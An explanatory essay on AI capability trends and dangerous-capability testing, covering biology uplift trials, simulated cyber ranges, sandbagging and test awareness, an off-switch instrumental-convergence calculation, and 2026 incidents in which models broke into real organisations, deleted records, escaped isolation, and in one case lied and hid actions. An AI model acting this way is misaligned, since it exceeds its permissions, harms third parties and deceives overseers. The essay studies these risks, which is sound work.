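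Three of the four measures, the index, the time horizon and a combined score on mathematics tests, showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the researchers couldn't settle on a precise rate of growth.

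The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't been training their models to work that way. This is limited evidence, because WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But the three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

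Whether a faster trend continues depends on what caused it. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR's January update, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It nevertheless predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips. Once the share reaches 50%, reallocating compute can only double the amount, and further growth has to come from more chips or better methods.

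That argument is sound, but it doesn't allow for a second source of improvement arriving in time. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, just when gains from reinforcement learning were supposed to be running low. In November Kinniment and colleagues were still describing rapid improvement. But a measure that is running out of hard tasks is poor at detecting a slowdown, so the prediction may still prove right for some period that nobody could measure well.

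### One jump, two growth rates

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example of how much depends on the analysis. Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had risen along a nearly straight line for years. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored roughly 153. Mythos Preview scored roughly 161 two months later, a gain that had previously taken about six months. (These two scores are readings from a chart, because *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic published the results only as a plot.)

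To say how much faster progress had become, Anthropic had to choose a breakpoint, the moment at which the old trend ends and the new one begins. It tried several:

| New trend starts at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both rows use the same models and scores. The later breakpoint leaves less time for Mythos Preview's lead to build up, so the line must be steeper. If each rate held for a year, the two forecasts would differ by almost 40 points, about twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale.

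Nearly all the evidence for a new trend came from one model, Mythos Preview. Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. That doesn't prove Mythos Preview was a fluke, since Opus 4.7 was a less powerful product and a family's best model is the one that matters when judging danger. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the new trend would continue. It attributed the gain to human research and not to help from AI, but wouldn't publish the details. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, adds that there were too few tests hard enough for a model this strong, and that the result was sensitive to which tests Anthropic included.

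The sensible reading is that Mythos Preview was clearly better than the old trend predicted, but that nobody could have known the new rate from that one model. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same problem in their dispute about EfficientZero, because they had to decide what to compare a jump with before they could say how big it was. OpenAI's loss curve also calls for some caution, since its steep section is based on less than a year of models, although it does include several.

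### Does AI ability have equal units?

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the problem is much more basic than breakpoints. He says that talk of AI speeding up, slowing down or taking a big leap needs a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. He doesn't think any measure of AI ability works this way.

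He goes through them in turn. Scoring 6 out of 10 on a test doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics than a person who scored 4. Pretraining loss is like reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise and fall in step with it. The index's apparently equal units come from the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumes. In the worked case above, moving from 27% to 88% counts as 3 units only because of that formula, and another S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well and give different gaps.

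Lewis observes that if each hour of time horizon were an equal unit of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything in AI before it. Almost nobody believes that, so people plot time horizons on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, which turns the curve into a straight line. Lewis says the index's steady line and the time horizon's steep curve are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis.

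He also worries that the tests depend on the models, because researchers write new tests to tell current models apart. A change in how they write tests could look like a change in AI. The index and the time horizon both show the acceleration of 2024, but they could share the same measurement error.

A model that scores higher on good tests is still probably better, even if nobody can say by how much. Lewis checked how much the index adds to a simple ranking of the models and found that its scores correlate with that ranking at about 0.97.

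Games are a partial exception. Chess players have Elo ratings, whose units are equal in the sense that a given gap in rating always means the same odds of winning. AlphaZero, MuZero and their relatives can therefore be measured on a more uniform scale than the GPT models. But Elo measures only winning, and Lewis points out that it gives odd results even there. The best chess programs would never lose to a human, which implies an infinite gap in rating, but we wouldn't want to say that they are infinitely better at chess.

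Lewis is right that none of these scales measures ability the way a thermometer measures heat, but their trends can still be useful for forecasting. Suppose a family's horizon was two hours last year and four hours this year. A straight line in hours predicts six hours for next year, while another doubling predicts eight. If the horizon reaches eight hours and keeps doubling in later years, then doubling is the better forecasting rule, whether or not the step from four hours to eight is the same amount of progress as the step from two to four. Epoch AI's test likewise judges a curve by how well it predicts unseen data, so its conclusion that straight lines predict well for reasoning models doesn't depend on a point being a true unit of ability.

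This reply works for some claims but not others. People can check a forecast like "The horizon will probably reach a month by such a date", but "AI is improving twice as fast as before" depends on a scale, which the speaker should specify. The first kind of claim is more useful for judging danger, because what matters is when a family will be able to do a particular harmful thing, and that date is the same however anyone numbers the axis. Somebody still has to find out which score corresponds to that ability, though, and Pachocki's uncertainty about what lies at 0.68 shows how hard that is.

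### What Cyc's growth measured

A number can also grow on schedule for decades without bringing general ability any closer, as the number of facts and rules in the program Cyc did. Its builders hoped to create general intelligence by writing down common sense by hand. They entered facts and rules one at a time, and when Cyc failed at a problem, they asked an expert how to solve it and entered the answer. They expected Cyc to start reading and learning for itself once it knew enough.

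Thane Ruthenis recounts the history of Cyc in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). Cyc grew to 30 million assertions, at a cost of $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The total doubled about every six years. At that rate it would reach 100 million in 2032, which its builders hoped would be enough for Cyc to know as much as a typical person. Despite the exponential growth and the precise forecast, Cyc never became general. The total measured only what people had put in, so it would have kept rising for as long as somebody paid them, whether or not Cyc was learning to do anything new.

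Ruthenis thinks language models repeat this on a huge scale. Companies pay experts to write questions, worked answers and practice environments for the skills they want, and the models improve at those skills. On this view, rising scores reflect how much the companies have spent on preparation. Ruthenis still estimated a chance of about 20% that language models would lead to a transformative technology or to human extinction. In the post itself, Mowshowitz argued that GPT-5 was on trend and a very large improvement over GPT-4, and that it had disappointed people mainly because OpenAI had released so many models in between.

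Both men could be right about the trend, since Cyc was on trend too. The cases differ in whether a family improves at things its developers didn't prepare it for. The index and the time horizon measure this better than Cyc's count did, because they record successes at tasks rather than facts entered. They can still mislead if developers train for the kinds of task in the tests. WeirdML's steady line is some evidence that this happens, because developers hadn't focused on that test.

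The mathematical results of 2026 are stronger evidence on the other side. No expert could have supplied the answer to the unit distance problem or the Unique Games Conjecture, because no expert knew it. Cyc produced nothing comparable in decades of growth. Ruthenis's comparison may still hold in subjects where machines can't check the answers. In those subjects, the best evidence would come from giving several generations of the same family new tests that developers haven't seen.

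## How are dangerous abilities tested, and what does a low score show?

A rising trend shows that a model family is improving, but not whether its latest model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a power company. Developers and governments test for those abilities directly, usually before a release. A model that succeeds at a realistic test clearly has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because it may have failed for reasons that wouldn't stop an attacker.

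### Four kinds of test

The tests range from quick quizzes to trials that take months. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the large developers run them. Tests that more closely resemble real harm generally cost more.

The easiest method is to compare a new model with an earlier one on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A new model that scores consistently lower than one already judged safe enough to release is probably safe enough too. If it scores about the same as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with the same safeguards. This works well for a small model that is far behind the leaders. It is little use for the most capable model in the world, because no earlier model is stronger, and it can miss a new kind of ability. A model that has learned to interpret photographs from a laboratory, for example,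 might be more useful to an attacker than its benchmark scores suggest.

A bottleneck test is more specific. Experts identify a step that usually stops attackers, and testers find out whether the model could get someone past it. In biology, testers often compare the model with specialists. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. But experts may pick the wrong bottleneck. A model that can't devise a new biological threat might still help somebody make a known one. Testing one model at a time can also miss the danger of using several together.

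In a threat simulation, a model, or a person using it, works through a large part of an attack in a safe setting. For example, an agent might try to take over a replica of a company's network. The simulation includes most of the attack's steps, so testers don't have to guess which one matters most. But they have to replace anything dangerous with a harmless substitute, and they often supply things that a real attacker would have to find, such as a laboratory.

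An uplift trial measures how much risk a model adds to what people could already do. Researchers randomly give some people the model and others only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and compare how well they do. The Forum treats such trials as a form of simulation, but a simulation without a control group doesn't show how much of the participants' success is due to the model.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) asked people with little relevant training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a model from the start, some had only a search engine, and others planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. They sometimes rated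 the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as those of an expert teacher, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. Even excellent instructions add little if people can get almost as far without them. The experts graded only plans, so the results don't show whether anyone could have carried them out.

A trial also needs enough people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which ten novices used an early version of a new model called Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score, so the other nine must have averaged only about one point each. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The mostly low scores give this some support, but comparing the two groups doesn't, because nobody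 worked without AI. The report also treats the high scorer as an outlier that made the averages unreliable. That is statistically correct, but the high score still matters because an attack needs only one novice who can use the model well.

### Tripwires and limit evals

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) first asks which abilities would justify expensive precautions, and then how anyone could test for them. He calls such an ability a tripwire. It is the X in a commitment of the form "if a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place", even if that means delaying the model.

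He wants every tripwire to come with a plausible account of how the harm would happen. He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. (Both are well short of a global catastrophe.) He left out risks that a quick and cheap fix would remove, since nobody needs to prepare for those years ahead. One of his six tripwires is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Here are the other five, with the kind of test he suggests for each:

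| Tripwire | The hardest practical test |
|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
| Bring a middling state weapons programme up to the level of a top team | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally take the best experts |
| Bring a middling state's hackers up to the level of the best intelligence services | Comparable hackers attempt difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to take part |
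| Greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Specialists get early access to the model, and testers see whether they find many more flaws |
| Make professional persuasion far cheaper | Experts design an AI campaign, and a randomised trial measures the cost of changing each person's mind |

A limit eval, in Karnofsky's term, is the hardest relevant test that somebody could in principle run within about a year. It is too slow and expensive for routine use, but it gives designers of cheaper tests a target. Suppose a limit eval tests whether a model can properly advise a novice, and doing so requires spotting a common laboratory mistake in a photograph. A model that fails a quick quiz on such photographs would also fail the limit eval, so nobody needs to run the expensive test. A model that passes the quiz might or might not be dangerous.

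A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the tripwire ability in the real world, which is messier than any test. But developers would have no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky thinks they should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and add the protections.

### What a large biology trial found

One of the closest approximations to the first of these limit evals is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus not known to cause disease as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and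 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This result is consistent with AI making no difference, but also with a fairly large benefit, because the trial was too small for such low success rates. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

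The AI group did better in four of the five tasks. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the top of the range was 2.35, so if 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, at most about 16% would succeed with it. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out that they helped.

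Novices did far better on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people without a science background, who answered questions over two months, and 47 people with a technical background, who worked on longer tasks that involved programming. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. However, the models did better alone, which suggests that novices often failed to get the best results from them.

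Lack of hands-on skill is one possible explanation for the difference between these results. Such skill is hard to learn from text, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' chats and notebooks, found another cause in a task that required people to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the correct materials, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had also asked for incorrect materials, and then used those. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 is 41%.

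Some of the people who chose wrongly would probably have failed later anyway, so 41% is the most optimistic figure. But bad advice from the models explains part of the disappointing result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. They also handle badly written questions much better. Repeating the trial with newer models could well show more uplift.

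The trial also covered only novices. Experienced people have less to learn, and they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. In an Anthropic test, PhD-level biologists who had an AI model scored an average of 0.64 for their plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans weren't fully viable, and nobody had to carry them out in a laboratory. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, calls for studies of expert teams, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the goal is to invent something new.

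### Attacks on simulated networks

In cybersecurity, testers can simulate much more of the attack, because an agent can carry it out entirely by computer. They start with "capture the flag" exercises, which test single skills by having the agent exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a complete simulated network, where the agent has to combine many skills over hours or days.

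The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated network for testing cyberattacks, called The Last Ones. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But the network was small and weakly defended, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

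AISI then built harder ranges. The most difficult, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. It has much stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that both of these OpenAI models had taken control of the target systems in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had only the goal to go on, and they worked toward it by testing hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical time and cost:

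| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result shows what they can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. AISI also listed several ways the range was easier to attack than a real target. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there were no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack. One common Windows defence was switched off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake gave the models better starting access than AISI intended. The network was also small and kept everything on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

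The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these limits, since a real security team would have had 15 hours or more to notice the attack. But the test may also understate what the models can do, because AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. Zero Energy is strong evidence that leading models can break into a reasonably secure small network when nobody is defending it. It is much weaker evidence that they could break into a bank or an electricity grid, and even a successful break-in is only one step on a threat pathway.

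### Discoveries outside the tests

A test normally has an answer that somebody already knows, so it is a poor way to measure whether a model can discover a weakness nobody knows about, which is the ability behind Karnofsky's fourth tripwire. Two findings from 2026 are more informative because they concern real cryptography.

The first was an attack on HAWK, a method for creating digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would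 make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Mythos Preview needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

This shows that a model can find a serious flaw that specialists had missed, at a price a criminal group could afford. But nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no messages at risk. A researcher took part, so this is evidence of what a person and a model can do together. Cryptography is also close to mathematics, a subject that suits today's models unusually well.

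Anthropic and OpenAI announced the second finding on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). They said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses don't immediately threaten the public or affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

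Since two companies made the discovery independently, it probably wasn't luck, and others may be able to repeat it. But a real mathematical weakness can still take too much computing power to exploit, and without the details, outsiders can't judge how far this discovery is from a practical attack. The statement does show that public tests of released models can lag behind what a company's strongest models can do.

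### Why a capable model might score low

A low score is less reassuring the more often the test misses models that have a dangerous ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance a model has the ability, and that a model without it always scores low.

| Chance that the test misses the ability | Chance that a low-scoring model has it anyway |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
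| 90% | 18% |

The first test is very informative, while the last tells us almost nothing, even though the score is equally low in each case.

A common reason for missing an ability is poor elicitation, meaning that testers don't get the model to show everything it can do. The model may refuse a question it could answer. Attackers can often get around refusals, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends also testing a version with fewer restrictions, and perhaps training it further on the dangerous task. Testers may also give the model too little time or poor tools. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare them over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. On its cyber ranges, it allows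 100 million tokens and expects some models would improve further with more.

A model can also fail a test before reaching the part that measures the ability in question. AISI's Cooling Tower range tests attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it had much chance to attack the equipment. AISI therefore didn't conclude that the model was bad at industrial attacks.

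That caution proved justified when AISI soon afterwards tested a version from later in the same model's development. AISI reports that this version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. A score applies to a model only with the training and tools it had when it was tested. People outside the company may find better prompts or build better software around the model within months of its release. The Forum suggests allowing a margin for this, or treating each result as valid for a limited period. Testing again later doesn't help much with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take the copies back.

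A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would need to recognise a dangerous-ability test, have some reason to fail it, and fail in a way that doesn't look odd. Testers can check whether a model does unexpectedly worse on questions about weapons than on equally hard questions about harmless subjects. Extra training on the task may also expose a hidden ability, because it rewards the model for succeeding. Neither check is conclusive, since a model very good at sandbagging would make its mistakes look ordinary.

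AI models no longer seem to have much trouble recognising tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its behaviour. This doesn't mean that it changed its behaviour or hid an ability, since a model that suspects a test may still try its hardest. But testers can no longer defend a low score by saying that the model couldn't recognise the test.

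These problems affect low scores far more than high ones. Bad prompting and deliberate underperformance can't help a model break into Zero Energy. High scores can mislead in other ways, for example if the model saw the answers in training or the test was easier than the real task, as Zero Energy was. But a model that completes a realistic attack from start to finish has shown that it can do at least that much.

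### The argument from inability

For several years, developers justified releasing models by arguing that they couldn't do anything dangerous and were therefore safe. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article written around the start of 2025, describes how companies relied on low scores to support this argument. If a model does badly on a biology quiz, it is hard to see how it could guide someone through making a weapon.

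This is an excellent argument when its premise is true. A model that can't do harm is safe even if its safeguards fail, a criminal steals it, or it has picked up bad tendencies in training, and nobody has to understand its motives. The argument works for MuZero, which can't read a question about weapons. For a language model, the argument works if the test covers something an attacker would need from the model, the testers have tried hard to elicit the ability, and the model fails by a wide margin. An easy test is then better than a hard one, because failing it is more reassuring.

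But easy tests stop being useful once models pass them, which now happens very quickly. The biology benchmark LAB-Bench appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts, according to Transformer. In cybersecurity, AISI's set of shorter tasks includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. Claude Opus 4.6 had also reached the maximum on Anthropic's automated tests of whether it could replace a junior researcher, so the company relied on a survey of 16 of its staff, who said it couldn't.

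Harder tests are expensive and, above all, slow. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, which could easily cost more than $1 million. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and the companies released four new leading models while it was running. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a similar trial in hacking, which had 157 participants and ended in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The trial author at METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check what the quicker tests mean. That seems sensible only if the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after its release and a few months of higher risk are tolerable.

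There is also a limit to how realistic tests can be. A test supports the argument from inability only if a dangerous model would pass it and the current model fails it. As models improve, such a test has to get closer to the harm itself, but testers can't ask people to release a real pathogen. Even a realistic computer test can go wrong. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people.

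A very hard test may also give little warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. Sol's score showed that it couldn't do the task, but not that the next generation would do it reliably. Counting completed steps helps reveal progress earlier. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 was getting through half of the attack before any model had finished it.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted in the Transformer article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was about right in cybersecurity. A model completed a simulated attack on a whole network a little over a year later, and nobody can now argue that the best models are too incapable to be dangerous in hackers' hands. In biology the argument is weaker but hasn't quite failed. The laboratory trial found no clear uplift for novices, but the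 models it tested are now more than a year old, and developers had already begun adding safeguards because they couldn't rule the danger out.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, expected developers to replace the old argument with a weaker one, that a model can't do dangerous things while people are watching it very closely. They would then have to test the safeguards, for example by checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests, or by assuming that it will try to cause harm and checking whether its monitors catch it. Chan told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on tests like these.

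## Does what a model tends to do matter as well as what it can do?

When a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to do harm, it has to argue that the model won't. This argument offers little reassurance about misuse, because the only tendency that helps is refusing harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can train that away. It is more reassuring about loss of control, where nobody asks the model to do harm. A system with no tendency to act against its operators won't take the first step toward loss of control, however capable it is.

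### Why almost any goal could favour power

A calculation with invented numbers shows why Carlsmith and others expect capable planners to seek power. Suppose a planner always picks the action that gives it the best chance of finishing its task. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off, in which case it will never finish. If it keeps running, it will finish 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing is therefore 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, if it leaves the off switch alone. Disabling the switch, if it could do so without any risk, would raise that to 90%.

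The calculation is the same whether the task is booking flights or curing malaria. Researchers call this instrumental convergence because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, including the pursuit of money and computing power that Carlsmith describes.

Now suppose an attempt to disable the switch might fail, and that people shut the planner down if it does. If the attempt works with probability *q*, the planner's chance of finishing is 0.9 × *q*, which exceeds 72% only when *q* is above 80%. A planner that estimates a 50% chance of success will therefore leave the switch alone. Its operators will see the same behaviour as they would from a planner that would not resist being switched off, so good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence about a stronger one. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) examines how to control a system's motives even where going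 rogue would succeed.

All this assumes a planner that pursues a single goal everywhere. MuZero comes close to that inside a game, but language models may not work this way. *Physics of RL*, an essay on which habits reinforcement learning strengthens, points out that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every situation in its training. A model like that would have no overall goal that power could help it achieve. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly aimed at scoring well.

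Even Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of today's models that talks to people and apologises to them doesn't seem to be in charge of the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to Germany's ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who gave the Soviets reassurances that he probably believed, and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning against trusting a model's friendly words, but a model divided in this way is also far from the single-minded planner in the calculation.

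The objection is a good reply to the claim that every capable model *must* seek power. It does less to rule out smaller-scale harm, which a model could cause without any long-term goal by pursuing its current task too persistently for a few hours.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. But a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left Claude connected to the internet. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

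| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and entered a security company's database | Kept stating that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside systems | Decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
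| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Had been unable to abort its task |

When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on July 30, 2026, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic had changed its view by September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the earlier events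 were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue, and that the models were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

That finding doesn't cover a fifth case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model then took unauthorised actions. Christiano described what appears to be the same case in a November lecture. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports him saying that the agent had lied to a software maintainer and tried to hide what it had done. So it would be wrong to say that Claude models never conceal anything.

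The problem is evidently not limited to Anthropic's training, since other companies had similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed a break-in, and The Indian Express reported Google's incident in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

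On containment, the four Claude incidents mainly show human error. The models didn't have to escape, because the connection was already open, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four. OpenAI's case is more worrying in this respect, because its models did get out of an environment meant to hold them.

The incidents are stronger evidence of ability. AISI's Zero Energy range left open whether models could break into real organisations, and these models did. The incidents don't show how often they would succeed, because the victims weren't chosen to be representative and nobody published how well defended they were.

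The evidence about intent suggests that the models were persisting with an assigned task more than pursuing goals of their own. Mythos 5 looked for money and login details that would help it finish the exercise, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But Anthropic found no sign that it was seeking them for any other purpose, and some of the models tried to stop the task. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal model stopped partly by luck, since it usually kept attacking in reruns.

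A system with such narrow aims could still do enormous damage if it were running a power grid. But for humanity to lose control permanently, systems would probably have to keep working against people after their assigned tasks ended, and there is no evidence of that in the four cases Anthropic assessed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

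### Does a lower rate make a model family safer?

Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents to see whether newer models would behave better. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the action only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

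Another test uses a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from everything else, which Anthropic has deliberately weakened. Researchers count the scenarios in which the model uses credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security gives the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026):

| Model | Share of scenarios |
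|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 39% is too large to dismiss. The difference between the two newer models, 3.1% versus 3.3%, is probably meaningless, since distinguishing those rates with much confidence would take about 60,000 independent scenarios per model.

A low rate can still produce many lapses. If a model faced 100 independent situations like those in the test, a 3.1% rate would give a 96% chance of at least one lapse (1 − 0.969^100). Such situations should be far less common in ordinary work than in a test designed to create them. But companies use these models on a very large scale, and if the rate fell to a twelfth while the number of risky situations grew a hundredfold, there would be about eight times as many lapses as before. Each lapse could also do more harm, because the newer models are more capable.

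The low rate may also partly reflect test awareness, since Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models.

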